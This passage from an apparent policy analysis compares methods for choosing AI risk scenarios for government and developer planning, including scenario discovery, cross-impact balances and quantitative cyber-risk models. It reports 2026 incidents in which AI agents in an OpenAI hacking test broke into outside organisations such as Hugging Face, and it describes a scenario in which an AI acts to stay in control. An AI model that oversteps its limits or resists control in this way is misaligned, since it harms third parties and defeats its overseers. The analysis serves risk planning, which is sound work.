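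The government's argument works only if the worst case requires every important capability that other emergencies would require. The influenza scenario was about as severe as planners could make it, yet it didn't lead them to build mass testing. Similarly, planning for a very severe cyberattack by a criminal gang wouldn't prompt officials to work out how to make an AI developer shut down copies of its own model.

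### When readers take a severe case as the forecast

Severe scenarios can also lead people to overreact. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, reported concern that people might read reasonable worst cases as predictions. That summer, officials had published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, and fewer than 500 people in the UK died.

Climate researchers have argued about a similar problem for much longer. Around 2010, they chose four pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100 so that modelling groups could all run the same cases. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for its extra heating in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Its developers took it from about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy and didn't attach a probability to it.

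Many later researchers called RCP8.5 "business as usual" because it was the only one of the four scenarios with no climate policy. The phrase can mean either "what happens without new policy" or "what will probably happen", and many readers took it to mean the second.

In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that it was increasingly wrong to treat the high-emissions scenario as business as usual. Reaching such high emissions would generally require global coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100. They thought existing policies pointed to warming of around 3°C, rather than the roughly 5°C in that scenario. They wanted researchers to label the scenario clearly as an unlikely worst case and give more attention to mid-range scenarios.

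Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that its total emissions for 2005–2020 were within 1% of the historical figure and argued that it was still useful for planning up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that land-use emissions accounted for much of the match, and that fossil-fuel emissions were heading lower. In 2021 the UN's climate panel judged the likelihood of such high-emissions scenarios to be low but continued to use one to examine extreme risks.

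Both sides can be right about different decisions. Suppose a town could build a sea wall for £30 million that would prevent all flood damage. Without it, the damage would be £100 million in the severe case and £20 million in a moderate one. The wall is worth building if the severe case has a probability *p* for which

100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 30

or *p* above 12.5%. A council that takes the severe case as the forecast builds the wall. A council that gives it a 5% chance expects £24 million of damage and saves its money. But if a flood in the severe case would also destroy a £5 billion power station, even a 5% chance adds £250 million to the expected damage, and the wall is clearly worth it.

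AI scenarios published without probabilities could lead to a dispute like the one over RCP8.5. RCP8.5's developers didn't call it the likely future, but others did. The British futures also come without probabilities, and journalists will probably find "Take-Off" more interesting than "Slow Burn", whether or not it is more likely.

### What evidence is there from AI policy?

There is good evidence that officials use AI scenarios, but very little that the scenarios change what they do. Showing an effect would require knowing what the same officials would have decided with different scenarios, or with none.

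*Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, 2015) reports field experiments in which experts judged transport infrastructure investments before and after working through scenarios. The experts became more favourable to an investment if it proved useful in the scenario they had considered, and less favourable if it didn't. After considering several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options. The experiments didn't support the popular claim that scenarios make experts less confident in their judgements. The study measured the experts' opinions rather than actual investment decisions.

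No comparable published experiment seems to exist for AI policy, so the evidence is mostly accounts by the people involved. The British health department took the five futures seriously enough to spend time adapting them, but this doesn't show what its strategy would have been without them.

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises in which officials and companies talked through attacks on AI systems. It used the lessons to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on sharing information about such incidents. This doesn't show whether the playbook has made anyone respond better, and a different scenario might have produced much the same advice.

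The organisers of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI, have described patterns from 43 games. Participants play governments and companies, and their choices can reveal problems that a written scenario would leave out. But people who volunteer are probably already interested in the subject, and they don't face the real consequences of their choices.

#### Developers' thresholds

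A safety framework should have a more direct effect, because the company has said in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. The best example is from May 2025, when Anthropic took a precaution with Claude Opus 4 because its framework included a threshold for helping people make weapons. If the framework had covered only cyberattacks, the same test results would not have led to any precaution.

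Anthropic might have added the safeguards even without a written threshold, since its staff were already worried about biological weapons. A company can also act on a harm that isn't on its list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework but still restricted the use of its models in political campaigns. The list probably affects how much testing a harm gets and how hard it is for managers to ignore the results, but outsiders can't easily measure either effect.

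#### Scenarios or incidents?

British policy on loss of control shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a scenario from the effect of a real event. The science department had its loss-of-control scenarios by February 2026, but the Cabinet Office did not announce its emergency work on AI agents until October, after the break-ins.

The order of events suggests that the incidents had more influence than the scenarios, at least on what the government was willing to announce. But the scenarios may have helped officials recognise the incidents as an early form of something they had already considered, or given them a draft plan. People outside government can't tell whether they did, because the science department hasn't said how anyone used the scenarios.

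## What methods would choose scenarios better?

A health ministry that considers only futures in which AI advances slowly and stays secure will connect all its hospitals to AI agents without asking when that plan would fail. One method of choosing scenarios uses a computer to search for the conditions under which a plan would fail. Other methods check whether the parts of a scenario are consistent with each other, or spread a small set of scenarios across the range of possibilities.

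### Searching for the futures where a plan fails

*Thinking inside the box* (Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, 2010) describes a computer search called scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines a scenario in this method as a set of future states in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals.

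Analysts begin with a plan and a definition of failure, such as hospitals cancelling more than 20,000 operations in a year. They run a computer model of the plan hundreds or thousands of times, changing the uncertain factors each time, and mark the runs in which the plan fails. An algorithm then looks for a simple description of those runs. The usual algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from the edge of one factor's range. Each time, it picks the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. Analysts then write a story about the region that is left, which is called a box.

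Suppose the ministry simulates 1,000 futures, varying how often criminals attack, how long repairs take, how much the wards depend on AI and how fast AI improves. Fast adoption fails in 100 of them. The algorithm finds a box of futures with more than four serious attacks a year and repairs that take over three days. The box contains 90 futures, and fast adoption fails in 80 of them. Its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains, is 80/100, or 80%. Its density, the share of its futures that are failures, is 80/90, or about 89%.

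The pace of AI progress doesn't appear in this description. A ministry that got this result would know that scenarios built around pace were a poor test of its plan. It could then look for ways to hedge against frequent attacks and slow repairs. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes finding such hedges as the purpose of the method.

In practice, boxes often fit the cases less neatly. Bryant and Lempert's example was a proposed US requirement for renewable energy. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software guide that follows their work, searches 882 runs for 89 cases of interest. The first box holds 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100%, but its coverage is only 51%. It also restricts six factors, which is a lot for a minister to remember from one scenario.

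A box also sets separate limits on each variable, so it can't follow a diagonal boundary. The real danger might have such a boundary if it lies wherever attackers improve faster than defenders. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* tested a method that can draw sloping boundaries and found that it did no better than the established methods.

Analysts usually spread their runs evenly across the possible values, including unlikely ones, so the density of a box isn't the probability that the plan will fail. A box full of failures may describe conditions that will almost certainly never occur.

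Uncertain Futures' *scenario discovery* lists climate adaptation and water management among the method's uses. Researchers can calculate how a reservoir responds to a drought, but nobody has an equally good model of how a society responds to AI, and this is the main obstacle to using the method for AI policy. If the ministry's model leaves out criminals, the algorithm can't find scenarios that involve them. The result also applies only to the plan being tested, so a tax authority testing its own plan against the same 1,000 futures would get a different scenario. Scenario discovery therefore can't replace a shared set of scenarios such as the British one, but a department could use it to look for what the shared set leaves out.

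### Checking whether the parts of a future fit together

In 2023, British officials used morphological analysis to compare outcomes in pairs. Cross-impact balances, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, adds up the influences of a scenario's other factors on each factor. A scenario passes only if these combined influences do not push any factor away from its outcome in that scenario.

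Analysts list the factors and their possible outcomes, then score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders every outcome of the other factors. They can base these scores on published research or expert judgement, as Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains. The table gives invented scores for three factors with two outcomes each. A positive score means that an outcome promotes the one at the top of the column, and a negative score of the same size means that it promotes the opposite outcome equally strongly.

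| If this is true | Steady progress | Good security | Strong cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | | +1 | 0 |
| Fast progress | | −2 | −1 |
| Good security | 0 | | +1 |
| Poor security | +1 | | −1 |
| Strong cooperation | +1 | +2 | |
| Weak cooperation | −1 | −2 | |

A future with steady progress, poor security and weak cooperation, much like the first one missing from the British set, is consistent. The totals for good security (1 − 2 = −1) and strong cooperation (0 − 1 = −1) are both negative, so poor security and weak cooperation fit. The total for steady progress is 1 − 1 = 0, which allows either outcome.

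If cooperation is strong instead, the total for good security rises to 1 + 2 = 3, and poor security no longer fits. Comparing outcomes only in pairs might have kept the future with strong cooperation and poor security, because no two of its outcomes are impossible together.

Three of the eight combinations pass with these scores. One resembles Augmented Growth, another Take-Off, and the third is the missing future. A future like Transformation Economy fails because weak cooperation undermines its good security.

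A single disputed score can change this list. If an expert thought that security failures bring countries together, they would change the score for poor security's effect on cooperation from −1 to +1. The missing future would then fail the test, while the one like Take-Off would still pass. The Government Office for Science's own stories support both views. In Augmented Growth, earlier AI incidents lead countries to cooperate, while in Open Frontier, cyberattacks by states increase tension. If officials published such a table, critics could see which judgement had removed a future.

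Scoring takes a lot of work. The six British axes with five levels each would need 6 × 5 × 25 = 750 scores, and many would be guesses. Officials could reduce the work by using two or three levels for each axis, but this would again leave the middle levels untested. People typically use the method for energy, climate and sustainability research, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute that developed it.

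### Spreading a small set across the possibilities

Several consistent futures may be nearly the same, so planners still have to choose among them. In distance-based selection, they score every candidate on each axis and pick a set that leaves no plausible candidate far from all the chosen ones. The simplest measure of distance between futures *x* and *y* adds the differences on every axis:

d(x, y) = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

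The missing future might score 3 for capability, 2 for distribution and access, 1 for security, 4 for adoption, 3 for labour displacement and 1 for cooperation. Its distances from the five published futures are:

| Published future | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-Off | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
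| Open Frontier | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Augmented Growth | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Slow Burn | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |

By this measure, the British set is quite good. Its two closest futures, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, are 8 apart, and the missing future is only 4 from Take-Off. An algorithm that chose futures only by distance would therefore be unlikely to add it.

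But a minister would need very different policies in the two futures. In Take-Off, Britain's main problems are finding out whether the leading AI system is trustworthy and persuading the American partnership behind it to act. In the missing future, many ordinary systems malfunction or help criminals. Ministers could do much about this at home by limiting what agents may do in hospitals, paying for manual backups and making companies report incidents. Manual backups would save lives in that future, but they might achieve little against an AI system that outperforms experts and acts to stay in control.

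The scores don't show this because they weight every axis equally. The futures differ by two points on capability, which is the difference between AI that matches an average person at most mental tasks and AI that beats experts at nearly all of them. If planners gave capability triple weight, Take-Off would be 8 points away and Transformation Economy would still be 6 away, so the nearest scenario would change. The data don't show which weights are correct.

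Choosing scenarios by distance alone can also produce contradictory ones. A future that scores 1 on adoption and 5 on everything else is at least 10 away from each of the five British futures, so an algorithm would choose it before the missing one. In the chosen future, AI replaces huge numbers of workers even though employers use it mainly for certain tasks and tightly limit its autonomy. Planners should therefore check that a scenario is consistent before they measure its distance from the others.

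A better measure would count two futures as close if the same policies worked in both. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, did something like this informally for its AI scenarios. Its staff asked whether changing one factor would alter a scenario's implications for decision-makers, and merged the versions where it wouldn't.

### Tracing and measuring the paths to harm

Developers and emergency planners need methods for identifying specific accidents and attacks. One is system-theoretic process analysis, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed to find hazards in complex systems such as aircraft. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it at the wrong time or stopped too soon. Finally, they work out how each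 failure could happen.

An analysis of OpenAI's hacking tests would have included the on-call staff, who could pause a run. The analysts would have had to consider a case in which agents misbehaved and the staff let the run continue, which is what happened in June 2026. They might not have imagined 700 agents attacking Hugging Face, but they would have examined the test itself as a possible source of harm, which the published risk documents mostly failed to do. The method takes a lot of staff time, and its results depend on what the analysts count as part of the system. If they had left out the internet connection, they could have missed the problem too.

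#### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cybercrime. They combined types of attacker, target and method, then narrowed the combinations to nine scenarios with help from four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that had been common and removed those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state spying on another government.

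For each scenario, the team estimated four quantities:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 gangs each attack 20 companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage per success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises all four quantities by a fifth, the harm slightly more than doubles, because 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07. Errors also multiply, so if each true value could be half or twice its estimate, the total could be anywhere from about $6 million to $1.6 billion.

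Murray and colleagues first used historical data and expert reviews to estimate the harm attackers would cause without significant help from AI. They then asked how each quantity in that estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking tests. One test has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the other has 40 real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To scale up the method, the team also had language models act as experts and produce estimates for the scenarios. A computer then drew thousands of values from the estimates to produce a range for the total harm.

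In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the expected harm. A model that could reliably solve every task in the tests would increase it significantly further. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. All four quantities contributed to the increase.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the dollar amounts than about a step's chance of success. They also disagreed more as the hacking tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. The simulated experts were more confident than the real ones, and often predicted smaller increases in attackers, attempts and damage. They may have been more careful or less aware of what they didn't know.

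Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. For example, the hacking tests don't measure skill at deceiving people, which at least two of the nine scenarios depend on. The work is more useful for finding where experts disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may not notice that one expects ten times as many attackers as the other, but they will if they have to write the numbers down. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method for use on other risks.

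Quantifying scenarios doesn't correct a poor choice of them. All nine scenarios begin with a human attacker, so none resembles the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Preferring attacks that were common in the past makes sense for ransomware, but it makes new kinds of attack less likely to be chosen. A company that used only this method could measure known crimes carefully and still miss the next incident like the one at Hugging Face.

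### Publishing what was left out

Report writers can list the scenarios they considered and explain why they dropped some. CFG did much of this for its AI scenarios. It started with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't, giving 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It published reasons for dropping factors and examples of the combinations it rejected.

For instance, CFG ruled out an escalating race between the US and China in which AI speeds up AI research less than threefold, because it thought governments wouldn't give AI that much priority without faster gains. This judgement removes 128 of the 512 combinations. CFG explained its reasoning openly, so a critic could reply that states have raced to build weapons that improved quite slowly.

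The reasons are also informative when they are unrelated to plausibility. CFG left out a future in which powerful open-weight models are available without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. The British set has a similar gap, with no stated reason.

Publication also exposes mistakes. CFG says it lists all 25 factors, but the lists contain only 22. It defines a narrow American lead as less than a year in one place and as at least a year in another. These mistakes probably made little difference to the final stories, but outsiders could not have found them if CFG had published only its conclusions.

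A developer may have better reasons for secrecy, since its rejected scenarios could include workable ideas for attacks. It could publish the general subject of each rejected scenario and the reason for rejecting it, and show the details to reviewers it trusts. An official body could do the same. A House of Lords committee on risk planning criticised the secrecy of the British risk assessment in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) and called for more outside challenge.

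### Getting people to attack the list

Reviewers can improve a set of scenarios only if they are free to say that one is missing. CFG asked its 20 outside experts whether the scenarios were plausible and what gaps they saw, and it excluded people with direct ties to industry. The staff had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers expected a long, tense rivalry instead, so CFG published both endings.

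Finding independent reviewers is harder than excluding companies. Hobbs and Docherty, who led the OECD's work on trajectories, also contributed to CFG's scenarios, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh advised both CFG and the British government. A better panel might include people who know more about what breaks when AI fails, such as a hospital manager, a union official and an insurer, even though they know less about AI itself.

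The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that British governments regularly use red teams, groups whose job is to attack a plan and its assumptions. A red team for the British futures could have been given one afternoon to find a plausible disaster that none of the five covered. Its members wouldn't need to agree, since the office could publish their best cases alongside its own. But adding every case to the set would overwhelm readers. CFG aimed for no more than ten scenarios for this reason and ended up with five stories, each with two endings.

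### Adding probabilities

The UK already assigns probabilities to the emergencies in its risk register, but neither the Government Office for Science nor CFG assigns them to whole futures. CFG considered doing so but chose instead to draw attention to the decisions that lead to each future.

Planners could attach probabilities to smaller claims instead. In Transformation Economy, open-weight models are about 18 months behind the best closed ones. Officials could ask 20 forecasters for the chance that the gap will exceed a year in 2030, then publish the whole range of answers. If half said 10% and half said 60%, an average of 35% would hide the disagreement. But a department whose plan depended on a gap of more than a year would know from either estimate that it was taking a serious risk.

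Precise numbers can also make forecasters seem to know more than they do. CFG estimated how much computing power developers would use in each of its futures, and assumed that growth would slow by a factor of 0.85 in one and 0.875 in another. No evidence could justify choosing between figures that close. CFG sensibly tells readers to compare the trends instead of relying on any single value. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving ranges, as UK officials do in the register, and by stating what would change their minds.

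### Deciding in advance when to revise

Most scenario writers update their scenarios when they find the time. The British office took until 2026 to replace scenarios based on evidence from 2023. CFG revised its drafts during the project, adding an ending to its fastest scenario after Chinese companies released strong open-weight models. But CFG's evidence stops in April 2025, and its last changes didn't get the same structured review as the rest.

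Developers have come closer to a fixed rule for reviewing risks. Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months, and companies that sign the EU Code must consider past incidents whenever they look for risks. Neither rule specifies which events should prompt a government to revisit its scenarios.

The Government Office for Science encourages policy teams to choose measurements that would show which future is arriving. It could use those measurements as triggers for revising the set of futures. For example, it might promise a review within eight weeks if an AI agent broke into an outside organisation in a way that none of the futures described. Under that rule, the office would have had to review the futures published on 15 June 2026 once OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The threshold for a review would have to be high enough that the office wasn't rewriting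 the set every month, since departments can't test a five-year plan against futures that keep changing.
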